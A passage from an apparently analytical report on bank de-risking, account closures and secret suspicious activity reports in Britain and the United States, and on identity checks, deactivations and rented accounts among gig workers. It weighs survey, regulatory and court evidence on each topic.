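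Payment records are less alarming. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021), in *Heat versus Light*, checked the usual account of de-risking against data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment messages. The number of active correspondents fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, but the number of payments rose by about 45% and their value by about 22%. The value of payments rose by a quarter even in small island states, which lost the most correspondents.

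Averages like these can hide a country in trouble. In just over a third of jurisdictions the value of payments fell, and the places that lost the most banking links were not always the ones that lost business:

| Change, 2011 to 2019 | Correspondent links | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | −35% | +40% | −33% |
| Latvia | −39% | −59% | −78% |
| Mauritius | −42% | +73% | +30% |
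| Vanuatu | −58% | +45% | +65% |

Vanuatu lost more than half its correspondent banking links while its payments grew, so the number of links is a poor measure of harm. Payment totals are also flawed, because large transfers dominate them and a family that can no longer send $50 a month would not show up.

The price of sending remittances also fell worldwide, from about 9.5% of a $200 transfer in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the region that lost the largest share of its correspondents, the price rose slightly, from 5.9% in 2018 to 6.2% in 2019. Nance and colleagues acknowledge that prices might have fallen further without de-risking, but they doubt it because remittances grew faster between 2016 and 2020 than in nearly any other period since 1990.

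Research on trade comes closer to measuring what would have happened otherwise. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* describes a study of 17 emerging European markets. The researchers treated the tougher American enforcement of financial-crime law from June 2014 as an outside shock to the supply of correspondent banking, and compared countries that lost many correspondents with countries that lost few or none. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower on average in the first group, and import growth fell by 24 points more. These effects are very large, and the researchers also found a matching decline in exports among individual firms. But 2014 was also the year of war in eastern Ukraine and trade sanctions between Russia and the West, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated those shocks from the loss of banks.

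### Charities refused banking

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, added standards against terrorist financing. One described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse, on little evidence. The FATF removed the phrase in 2016, after years of pressure from charities, and asked countries to assess each organisation's risk instead. The label seems to have persisted in practice. At a workshop in 2018, compliance officials from a large bank complained that American examiners still asked banks for a list of the charities they served.

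The best figures on charities come from a nationally representative survey of American non-profits that the Charity and Security Network, an advocacy group, oversaw in 2016. Nance and colleagues report that two-thirds of the non-profits with international accounts had trouble getting financial services, though only 15% had trouble regularly. The most common problems were delayed transfers (37%) and higher fees (33%), and 26% described unusual or repeated demands for information. Peacebuilding groups were the most likely to have an account closed, and small charities had more trouble than large ones.

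Nance and colleagues point out that charities named Europe most often as the destination of delayed transfers, about twice as often as the Middle East and North Africa. They take this as a reason to doubt that terrorism rules explain the delays. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures count complaints without adjusting for the number of transfers, and American charities may send more money to Europe. A more persuasive finding is that 69% thought the problem had stayed the same and only 14% thought it was getting worse.

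The percentages can understate how much a delayed transfer matters to a charity, particularly one buying food or paying staff in a war zone. The US government knew little about how often such delays affected its own aid. After examining 18 projects in Syria, Somalia, Haiti and Kenya, the GAO recommended that the US aid agency USAID start collecting information on its partners' banking problems.

### Money-laundering rules or low profits

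Nance and colleagues accept that banks cut off whole regions and sectors, but they doubt that money-laundering enforcement was the main cause.

Correspondent banking relationships were already declining in 2011, before the largest fines. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the decline to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, after which banks had to hold more capital and concentrated on their most profitable markets. This timing is a good argument against blaming the fines alone, but a weaker one against blaming the rules, which date from well before the crisis. Sunrise Community Bank cited fear of liability when it closed remittance firms' accounts in 2011, a year before the American authorities announced the $1.9 billion penalty against HSBC that commentators often blame for the trend.

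The HSBC case also gives honest banks less reason to worry than it seems to. About $1.26 billion of the penalty was the forfeited value of the transactions. A US Senate investigation found that HSBC had knowingly understaffed its compliance department, left suspicious transactions unreviewed and helped clients evade sanctions on Iran. The penalty equalled 0.07% of HSBC's assets, and the bank's profits rose the next year. The IMF calculated that violations of money-laundering and terrorist-financing rules accounted for only 16% of banks' total misconduct costs, and most of the customer-check infractions concerned sanctions.

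A large bank can absorb such a penalty, but a bank the size of Merchants could not survive a small fraction of it. A regulator can also change a small bank's behavior without fining it. The order of June 2014 required costly work, and Merchants dropped the clients within eight months. The Mail & Guardian describes a similar response in Britain, where closures of remittance agents' accounts accelerated rapidly after the FCA sent a letter one July.

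Banks have attributed the decline in correspondent banking to both money-laundering concerns and profitability. In the World Bank's correspondent survey, 95% of large international banks named concern about money laundering and terrorist financing as a cause. Only 48% of banking authorities and 19% of smaller banks agreed, and both groups put more weight on profitability. The large banks made the decisions and should know why, but it suits them to blame regulation. The smaller banks had less reason to please regulators, but their correspondents had often left without telling them why. When HSBC withdrew from money-service businesses, it gave a commercial reason, saying in a statement quoted in Euromoney's *Money service businesses seek new banking suitors as regulations bite* that it was leaving businesses "that do not meet its investment criteria."

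These answers conflict less than they appear to, because checking clients is one of the costs that determine profit. In the example of the 100 remittance firms, the bank would keep its clients if they paid twice as much or if a failure cost it nothing, so it takes both the low fee and the penalty to explain the closures. A bank manager who closed the accounts could honestly give "profitability" as the reason, even if the rules had made the business unprofitable.

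The evidence that rules contributed to the closures is strongest where enforcement changed shortly before them, as with Merchants and in the European trade study. Low profits better explain the slow general decline that began before the big fines, and why banks left places where they did little business. Nobody has shown what share of the closures each cause accounts for. Relaxing the rules would therefore probably restore some accounts, but not those of clients too small to be worth serving under any rules.

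### What regulators did about it

For years the FATF maintained that it was a "misconception" to treat de-risking as purely a money-laundering issue. It said its standards told banks to manage risk client by client and that it had never asked them to drop whole categories of clients. In 2021 it began a review of four unintended consequences of its standards: de-risking, financial exclusion, undue pressure on non-profits and harm to human rights.

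In April 2023, the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking, as Congress had required. It named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, but recognised that compliance costs affect profitability and that banks were often unsure what examiners expected. Its recommendations included more consistent supervision and a study of how much notice banks should give before closing an account. Consistent supervision would reduce banks' uncertainty, and longer notice would give customers more time to find another bank, but neither would make a small remittance firm much more profitable for a bank.

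In February 2025 the FATF changed Recommendation 1, which requires countries to match their measures to the risk. Measures must now be "proportionate" to the risk rather than "commensurate" with it, and countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. New guidance on financial inclusion followed in June. The changes remove an excuse for checking everyone as strictly as possible, but they help low-risk customers most directly, and banks still rate remittance firms serving Somalia as high-risk.

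There is little sign yet that the changes have helped. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, interviewed officials, bankers and other experts during 2025 about the FATF's "grey list" of countries with weak controls. RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* reports that governments are under so much pressure to leave the list that banks adopt very cautious practices, which lead to higher costs and further de-risking. Most of the interviews took place after the wording changed, but countries had had only months to put the changes into practice.

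The share of adults worldwide with an account has been rising and reached about 79% in 2024. That figure predates the FATF's change of wording, however, and RUSI attributes much of the rise to wider access to mobile phones and digital services. RUSI found no consistent quantitative evidence on how greylisting affects access to finance, and recommends that countries compare their figures before and after being listed.

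## Account closures and secret reports in Britain and the United States

Banks also close or refuse individual customers' accounts, a practice called debanking. Political cases make the news, but many closures begin when software flags an unusual payment.

### From an alert to a closure letter

Suppose the owner of an American café deposits her weekend takings every Monday, usually $9,000 to $9,900 in cash, just under the $10,000 reporting limit. The bank's software raises an alert. An employee reviews the account, cannot rule out that she is avoiding the limit, and files a suspicious activity report. *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony 2026), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists transactions close to $10,000 as one of the most common reasons for such reports.

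A bank that files a report on a customer does not have to close her account. But if she turns out to be a criminal, a bank that kept the account open can be fined hundreds of millions of dollars, so each report counts against her. *Navigating the US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking*, a guide for banks by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes "three strikes and you're out" as a common policy. Three reports on the café owner would be much weaker evidence than they seem, because the same innocent habit would have produced all of them.

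The customer then usually gets a letter giving her 30 days to move her money, with little or no explanation, according to Anthony (2025) in *Before the European Parliament on the subject of Debanking*. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* cites an analysis of complaints in which many people said they had received no notice and often waited 30 to 60 days to get their money. People who complain have probably had worse experiences than most, but even one month without access to wages can mean missed rent.

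### Why the bank cannot explain

American law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them. In Britain it is an offence to tip off a customer about a report if this is likely to harm an investigation. Secrecy helps stop money launderers from moving the money before the police act. It also protects the employee who filed the report and spares innocent people the embarrassment of a public accusation.

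The secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. The café owner's till records would probably settle the matter in an afternoon, but she does not know that anyone doubts her deposits. The bank may ask about the deposits as part of its ordinary checks, but it cannot tell her that it filed a report or what the report contains. Anthony notes that even the employee who answers her call may not be allowed to know why the bank closed the account. If nobody shows the bank that the alert was wrong, the software will go on flagging other cafés for the same reason.

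Customers whom the bank never reported also tend to get no explanation, because the bank's safest course is to explain no closures at all. If it explained every closure except those that followed a report, a customer who received no explanation could guess that there had been a report.

Anthony wants Congress to repeal the confidentiality laws. Repeal would help the café owner, but also real launderers. Britain's partial solution keeps the reports secret but lets customers complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) explains that the ombudsman has a dedicated team for account closures, which can assess sensitive matters such as suspected financial crime and can make a bank reopen an account. Customers still have to argue their case without knowing what they are suspected of, and larger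 businesses and charities cannot use the service.

### The Farage case and the British figures

In 2023 Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, closed the accounts of Nigel Farage, the politician and Brexit campaigner. Journalists first reported that he no longer had enough money to qualify for an account. Farage then used his legal right to see the data the bank held about him, and obtained internal papers in which staff discussed his political views and the risk they posed to the bank's reputation. NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist.

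Farage was able to learn the bank's reasons because they concerned its reputation. British data protection law lets a firm withhold information if releasing it would hamper the detection of crime, so a customer suspected of money laundering who made the same request might learn very little.

The affair prompted the FCA to ask 34 banks and payment firms how many accounts they refused, suspended and closed. The ranges below cover the middle half of the firms for July 2022 to June 2023. A basic bank account has no fees or overdraft, and the nine largest providers must offer one to eligible people who cannot get an ordinary account.

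| Type of account | Applications declined | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.1% to 6.7% | 0.1% to 2.3% | 0.2% to 3.4% |
| Business | 0.2% to 11.4% | 0.05% to 1.8% | 1% to 6.9% |
| Basic | 1% to 35.7% | 0.03% to 1.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The FCA declined to calculate averages, partly because some firms counted accounts and others counted customers. By far the most common reasons firms gave were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. Closing an unused account does little harm, so the percentages overstate the problem by an unknown amount. They also don't show how many of the customers suspected of crime had done anything wrong.

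The refusal rates for basic accounts are misleading in a different way. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) examined why the rates varied so widely between banks. It found that some banks ran their financial crime checks before applicants reached the basic account form, and did not count people who failed those checks as refusals. A bank with a very low refusal rate could therefore be turning away as many people as the others. A gig platform that reported how many verified workers it later rejected could similarly understate exclusions if most happened during verification.

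Firms reported only four closures and four complaints involving a customer's political opinions. The FCA asked about each and concluded that opinions had not been the main reason. Most cases involved behaviour such as racist language towards staff. In 2024 it examined samples of case files and again found no political closures. But it warned that the records were poor. Many firms had put large numbers of cases under "other", and several changed the reasons they had given after checking the files by hand.

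The follow-up found more evidence of harm from financial crime checks. In what amounts to de-risking applied to individuals, banks often refused customers because of a general worry about a group they belonged to, or because checking them thoroughly would cost too much. Other customers could not understand the bank's requests for information or lacked the usual documents, such as a utility bill showing their address. Some banks turned away people with learning disabilities, assuming they needed someone with power of attorney. About 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022. Some did not want one, but people without an account can pay more for everyday bills and have trouble receiving wages.

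A basic account is of limited help to someone a bank suspects of financial crime, because banks can refuse one on those grounds, though not because of a customer's reputation. The FCA also saw no evidence that banks told customers about basic accounts when closing their ordinary ones for reputational reasons.

### British rules on notice and reasons

In late 2026, a British customer's rights when a provider closes their account depend on when they signed the contract. For open-ended payment-service contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, the provider must give 90 days' notice instead of two months', according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It must also give reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), and tell the customer about any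 right to go to the ombudsman. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and has kept the same contract still gets two months' notice, and the provider has no duty under the new rules to give them reasons.

There are exceptions for money laundering, terrorist funding, immigration and public order. DLA Piper's *Payment services and payment accounts* (2025) points out that none of them covers a bank's management of credit or reputational risk. Corporate customers can also waive these protections in their contracts.

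A new customer in Farage's position would therefore get three months to find another bank and a written explanation to challenge. The café owner, if she were British, might get neither, because her bank suspects a crime. If the bank closed her account only because she was too expensive to check, it would probably have to give her both, but the FCA's work suggests that banks do not always separate suspicion from cost in their records. The exceptions may also weaken the secrecy they are meant to protect, because as more customers come under the new rules, a sudden closure without reasons will look increasingly like a sign of suspicion.

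The exceptions would probably apply to any British account closures that resulted from checks on AI proxies. A bank that thought a customer was renting servers for an unknown requester would be likely to treat this as possible fraud or money laundering, and could then try to rely on those exceptions.

### The American order on fair banking

The United States has concentrated on politically motivated closures. President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), on 7 August 2025. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the firm disfavours for political reasons. It says that banks should base their decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", and it does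 not forbid closing an account over suspected crime.

Most of the order's instructions are for regulators. They had 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity, from the guidance and manuals they use to examine banks. They had 120 days to look for banks whose policies had encouraged political debanking, and could fine those that had broken existing law. Lenders in the government's small-business loan programmes had to find customers they had unlawfully turned away and offer to take them back. The order gives customers no right they can enforce in court and, unlike the British rules, does not entitle them to notice or reasons.

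The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks, examined nine of them. Its preliminary findings (OCC, 2025) list industries that banks restricted between 2020 and 2023, including coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, adult entertainment and digital assets. The OCC defined restrictions broadly, counting a requirement for extra internal approval as one, and several of the policies concerned financing for large projects such as Arctic drilling. Some banks also had policies more relevant to individuals, requiring a closer review of customers who had received bad press. One bank had a policy of reviewing customers who had experienced demonstrations or strikes.

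The OCC also told banks that it would consider political debanking when ruling on certain licence applications, and reminded them of the limits on sharing customers' records with the authorities. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, proposed a rule that would stop their staff from penalising banks over reputation risk or pressing them to close accounts because of customers' views.

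The OCC published its final report in October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. A reprint of its announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), says that all nine of the largest national banks had policies that "may have led" to customers losing services over their beliefs or lawful business. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, went further and called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination.

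### Political bias or compliance costs

The report does contain some strong individual cases. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes how PNC refused a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after staff objected to its owners' conservative views. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed mentions of its politics from internal records. Capital One turned away both abortion rights groups and a gun rights group. If staff sometimes edit records, a regulator cannot safely conclude that politics played no part just because the files don't mention it. This also slightly weakens the FCA's finding in Britain.

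The OCC admitted that it could not measure how common such cases are, and some of its examples did not show that politics caused the refusal. For example, an anti-immigration group whose views worried TD Bank had withdrawn its loan application because it did not qualify. The cases Brown lists all involve organisations, several of them seeking credit or commercial services, so they are weak evidence of why people lose ordinary current accounts. The OCC's neutrality is also in doubt, since it was working under a presidential order while the president was suing JPMorgan over his own closed accounts. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) reports that experts suspected political motives.

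The best-known evidence on the other side is a Reuters count, reprinted in Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). Since 2012, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had received 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts. Only 35, or about 0.4%, contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", and none of the 35 offered proof. Brian Knight of the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group that supports Trump's executive order, replied that customers may not mention politics because banks do not have to tell them much. His objection is fair, since the count measures only what customers suspected. It would also have missed a complaint that mentioned only being Muslim or liberal. But Knight's objection is not evidence that the hidden reasons were political.

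Anthony argues that the government causes most debanking. Some of his examples involve direct pressure, as when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote to banks telling them to "pause" cryptocurrency business, then never told them when they could resume. In others, the cost of complying with the rules pushes banks to drop customers. Anthony interprets several supposedly religious cases this way. Bank of America closed the accounts of a Christian charity working in Uganda, but it later emerged that the charity had not disclosed that one account served a debt-collection agency there. Muslims are more than twice as likely as the general public to have problems with financial institutions, and Anthony thinks the more likely reason is that they send money to countries banks consider risky.

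The conclusion that most cases are governmental depends partly on how Anthony defines them. He counts a closure as governmental if the cost of anti-money-laundering rules led to it, even if the bank made the decision alone. He also works from publicised cases and sometimes infers the motive from the circumstances. More than 300 accounts linked to the Trump Organization were closed after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Anthony thinks the investigations Trump then faced are a more likely explanation than Trump's politics, which is plausible but unproven. His study, published in January 2026, said that much more evidence was needed to blame widespread debanking on politics. The OCC's October report contains some evidence of political decisions but does not show that they were widespread.

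Banks' behaviour also suggests that compliance matters. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (De Koker and Casanovas, 2024) revisits a study that began in South Africa in 2011, when the law allowed simpler identity checks for low-income customers but many banks did not use them. Compliance officers told the researchers that where a rule was unclear, they designed procedures to satisfy every reading a regulator or court might adopt. Some banks found it easier to apply one strict procedure to everyone, and changing their computer systems to allow a simpler check was expensive. The researchers asked about identity checks, not closures, but the same caution would lead a bank to close a doubtful account.

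The two explanations are also hard to separate in a single case. The OCC accepts that anti-money-laundering rules can justify a refusal, but warns that banks can use them as a "pretext". Because the bank can't discuss any report it has filed, a customer can't tell a real suspicion from an excuse, and removing reputation risk from the manuals doesn't change that.

In July 2026 three American regulators warned banks about serving people not legally authorised to work in the United States. According to Anthony's summary in *Is Debanking the New Immigration Policy?* (2026), the government argues that borrowers who are deported cannot repay their loans. Anthony predicts that banks will respond by looking into every customer's citizenship and employment.

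### Cash reports above $200 at the southern border

The café owner's trouble came from a reporting threshold of $10,000. In March 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lowered the threshold to $200 for money services businesses (those that cash cheques, change currency or send money abroad) in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California near the Mexican border. FinCEN was looking for the proceeds of drug cartels, but most customers of these businesses are cashing pay cheques or sending money to relatives.

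Suppose a shop cashes a $400 pay cheque for a fee of 1%, or $4. If a clerk who costs $20 an hour needs 15 minutes to take the customer's details and complete a report, the report costs $5 and the shop loses money on the cheque. Eighty such customers a day would require 20 hours of form-filling. The shop could raise its fees, turn people away or close. Anthony thinks many of the affected businesses would probably have had to shut down if the courts had not stopped the order.

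Federal judges in Texas and California granted preliminary injunctions to businesses that had sued. Their rulings rested mainly on the law governing how agencies make decisions. In September 2025 FinCEN issued a new version that raised the threshold from $200 to $1,000, still below the national threshold of $10,000.

It is unclear whether lower thresholds catch more criminals. Anthony describes a 2026 congressional hearing at which Representative French Hill asked FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, how many criminals financial surveillance at the border had stopped, and she did not know. Some reports may have helped an investigation without anyone recording it, but FinCEN had imposed a measurable cost on businesses without being able to quantify the benefit.

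A cash threshold meant to catch AI proxies would have to be even lower, because the abusive jobs on RentAHuman typically paid far less than $200.

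## Identity checks on gig workers

A food courier may have to prove who he is every week, whereas a bank mostly asks for documents when someone opens an account. If the courier fails a check, he can be stopped from working immediately.

### How Uber checks a face

Uber asks couriers for a selfie in its app before they go online or between deliveries. When the check began in Britain, couriers could choose whether Microsoft's software or Uber's staff compared the selfie with their stored profile photo, according to Uber's *Identity verification* (2020). The software turned both images into mathematical representations and compared those. Software of this kind scores how alike two faces are, and the operator decides what score counts as a match. A stricter setting stops more impostors, but also more genuine couriers who have grown a beard or are in dim light.

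A mismatch was not necessarily fraud, because British couriers may send a substitute. Uber assumed the courier had done so and gave them 24 hours to name the person. Uber later told an employment tribunal that three human reviewers looked at any selfie the software had rejected, and that the selfie failed if at least two of them agreed with the rejection. A second recorded failure led to deactivation, which shut the courier out of the app, unless they won an appeal.

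Uber's rules are stricter in the United States, where it forbids account sharing. According to Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025), a mismatch temporarily blocks the account, and Uber may deactivate it after a review. Uber also uses software to look for signs of sharing, such as several devices linked to one account, and requires more selfies from the workers it flags. In 2025 Uber asked every active American driver and courier to verify their identity again.

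### The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it sent another message saying he had failed a face check. He replied that he had not shared the account with anyone and that the algorithm seemed to be racist, and he asked for a person to look at his photos. Uber cited "continued mismatches" and stood by its decision.

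After Manjang sued for race discrimination, Uber gave a different explanation. A preliminary judgment, the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, sets out both accounts. Uber said that Manjang had gone through 43 checks in under eight months. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed every time. Human reviewers handled the other seven and failed him once, in December 2020, over a selfie that Uber later judged to be dark but probably of him. Uber said it deactivated the account because of four login attempts in late April 2021, whose places and times suggested that more than one person was using it.

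If this is right, the face software was the only part of the system that always recognised him, although BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* presents it as the cause. His lawyers doubted that the record was complete, saying it left out selfies that the app had rejected and asked him to retake. Uber's witness described these as checks that had not worked, not as failures, but a courier waiting to start a shift might not notice the difference. The lawyers also argued that human reviewers can be racially biased, since people are known to have difficulty recognising faces of other races.

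Uber admitted that it had handled his complaint badly. The complaint went to a support team that could not see the face-check records and never passed it to the team that should have reviewed it. Uber restored his account on 16 September, four and a half months after closing it, and did not tell him.

The judge refused to strike out the claim. The two sides settled in March 2024, before a 17-day hearing planned for that November, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission, which helped pay for the case, reports in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that Uber did not admit liability. No court decided whether the checks discriminated, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to correct a mistake when the worker does not know what he is accused of. Many people whose banks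 have closed their accounts have had the same problem.

### Error rates by skin colour

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. The 3,991 participants used their own phones. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected 14% to 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One of the five rejected Black participants, and people with the darkest skin, significantly more often than its average of 15.8%. Three others came close to the same result for the darkest skin tones. That group had only 576 people, so the study could have missed real differences. It also left out people who gave up, who may have had the most trouble.

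Laboratory tests by the US Department of Homeland Security gave much lower figures. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a test with 1,633 volunteers in which the typical system failed to match about 0.2% of genuine pairs. With carefully taken selfies, the median failure rate was highest for Black participants, at 0.35%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that a later round again found most systems consistent across groups, but three of the 16 rejected more than half of genuine pairs.

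The tests differ so much partly because Fatima and colleagues counted every way the process could go wrong, including a blurred licence or a failed check that the person was really present. The laboratory figure covers only comparing two faces. A courier's weekly selfie falls between the two. Uber compares it with a profile photo, so there is no licence to scan, but couriers take it outdoors, often at night, on cheap phones. Microsoft acknowledges that dark or blurry images cause failed matches and that poor image quality can be concentrated in particular demographic groups.

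None of these tests gives an error rate for Uber's own check. Fatima and colleagues kept the suppliers anonymous, and platforms use different ones. Uber named Microsoft, while Deliveroo's *Selfie checks to keep your account secure* names Onfido. The closest figure comes from Uber, which said that more than 99% of drivers in a 2016 American pilot were "ultimately verified" and that unclear profile photos caused most mismatches. That figure does not show how many drivers lost a shift before they were verified.

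Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a much larger racial gap in a British test of police software. The software wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. But the police were searching for one face among more than 19 million custody photos, so these figures measure how often innocent people were wrongly picked out, not how often genuine workers were turned away.

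Small error rates matter more when a check is repeated. Suppose 1,000 honest couriers each take 43 checks, as Manjang did, and each check wrongly fails 0.2% of the time. About 80 couriers will fail at least once, and three will fail at least twice. If the error rate is 1%, about 350 will fail at least once and 70 at least twice. Two failures were enough for deactivation under Uber's old rule if the human reviewers made the same mistakes. These figures assume that errors are random, but in practice a courier with a poor profile photo will fail repeatedly, so fewer couriers will fail at all, but more of those who do will fail twice.

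### What suspended workers report

Surveys of suspended workers cover every kind of deactivation, and identity checks probably cause a minority of them. Rideshare Drivers United and Asian Law Caucus' *Fired by an App* (2023) surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Two-thirds had been deactivated at some time, according to The Root. About 42% said the app had cited customer complaints, and 30% said they had never received a legitimate reason.

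Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025) draws on interviews with 95 platform workers and a survey of 127 in Texas. Forty of the 127 had been deactivated, and the platforms eventually cleared nearly half of those 40, as Human Rights Watch (2025) told New Jersey's labour department. That is a high rate of admitted error, though the group is small. Of the workers surveyed, 35% said they could not cover a $400 emergency expense, so even a suspension that ends in reinstatement can leave a worker behind on rent.

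Appeals fared worse in a New York survey. Of 341 respondents, 154 had appealed to Uber and 86 to Lyft. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that 95% of those who appealed to Uber and 98% of those who appealed to Lyft were still deactivated. The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation partly funded by Uber, disputes this. According to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, the guild says more than 4,000 drivers in the city won reinstatement in one year. Both accounts could be true, because drivers who got their accounts back within a week had little reason to answer a survey about deactivation, and the guild's figure does not show how many drivers failed to win reinstatement.

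There is little data on lost income. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes a courier named McDougall who delivered for two apps until Uber Eats deactivated him. He then worked overtime to earn 70% of his previous income, negotiated lower credit card payments and paused his child support. His appeal succeeded after several months. An Uber spokesperson said that 99% of appeals are resolved within three days, which would make his case very unusual, but resolved appeals may include refusals.

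### Trapped wages on Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk pays people small sums for online tasks such as labelling images or answering surveys. The platform holds earnings in workers' accounts, so a suspended worker can lose access to money already earned and to future work. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) examines such suspensions with the help of Turkopticon, a group of workers who assist others in contesting them.

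Amazon's rules assume that each person has only one login and doesn't share it. Amazon once suspended a mother and son who were working from the same house because their shared internet connection made them look like one person taking the same survey twice. Turkopticon's organisers reached a manager, who restored the accounts, and Amazon gave the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

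Irani's evidence comes from workers who sought help and from Amazon's patents, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are, but it suggests why a platform might tolerate them. A shop that wrongly blocks a customer loses a sale, but Mechanical Turk has more willing workers than it needs and loses almost nothing by suspending one. Banks dropped small remittance firms for a similar reason, since checking whether a client was honest cost more than the client was worth. Irani proposes that platforms compensate workers for mistaken suspensions based on their past earnings, which would make errors cost the platform money as well as the worker.

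### The trade in rented accounts

Some of the workers these systems catch do share accounts. Irani describes Indian workers who could not get a Mechanical Turk account, so they shared one login around the clock and divided the pay. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a commercial version of this at Outlier, a company that hires people to train AI models.

Outlier sets pay according to local wages, so the same work earns far more on a Spanish account than on an Indian one. To open an account, a worker needs a local phone number, an identity document and tax details. People in poorer countries therefore have a reason to want a European account, but they need a European's help to get one because of the identity check.

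AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Felix began opening an Outlier account with a Spanish phone number. He hid his location with a residential proxy, a service that routes internet traffic through someone's home connection and is unrelated to AI proxies. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. If they had uploaded a genuine document, it would have belonged to a real Spanish resident, but Felix or whoever bought the account from him would have done the work.

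In a second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the tasks. Six people in Kenya responded, and one said a Canadian owner gave him half. On an account paying $35 an hour, the rate one seller advertised, a 40% share would give the worker $14 and the owner $21. The worker may still prefer this to local rates or to no work, since Outlier's sister company Remotasks had left Kenya in March 2024.

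The worker also takes most of the risk. If Outlier closes the account, any unpaid money is in someone else's name, and the worker has little basis for contesting the closure because he was not allowed to use the account. Buyers can also lose their money. The reporters paid another seller $70 for an account and $30 for an extra tool, and he demanded $50 more without delivering anything. Owners give their personal details to strangers, one of whom invited the supposed Spaniard to join a credit card fraud.

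Sellers have reason to exaggerate, so Felix's claim of ten new accounts a day is weak evidence of the size of the trade. Outlier appears to catch some of these accounts. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student working for Outlier in Germany had noticed many more bans. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour, but it did not directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

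Repeated selfie checks make renting out an account harder than a single check at sign-up does, because the owner has to be available whenever the app requires a selfie. An owner who is paid to stay near a phone can still pass them. The checks do the most harm to people with few alternatives. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants often borrow courier accounts, sometimes from friends at no charge. A stricter check would enforce the law on who may work, but it would also take away the only income some of these migrants have.

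### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to take remote jobs under false identities and pass much of their pay to the government. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI published guidance for freelance platforms and employers. They advised platforms to look for one account used from several countries in a short time, several accounts used from one IP address, and software for controlling a computer remotely. They also recommended video interviews and closer checks of documents.

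Identity checks catch crude forgeries, but they also make real people's accounts more valuable. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website that sold and rented accounts on freelance platforms. North Korean workers used some of these accounts. Prosecutors said Didenko had managed as many as 871 identities, and he later pleaded guilty. Google's security researchers reported in April 2025 that North Korean workers were still finding jobs in Europe through Upwork and Freelancer. Some workers clearly got past the checks, but these cases don't show how many were kept out.

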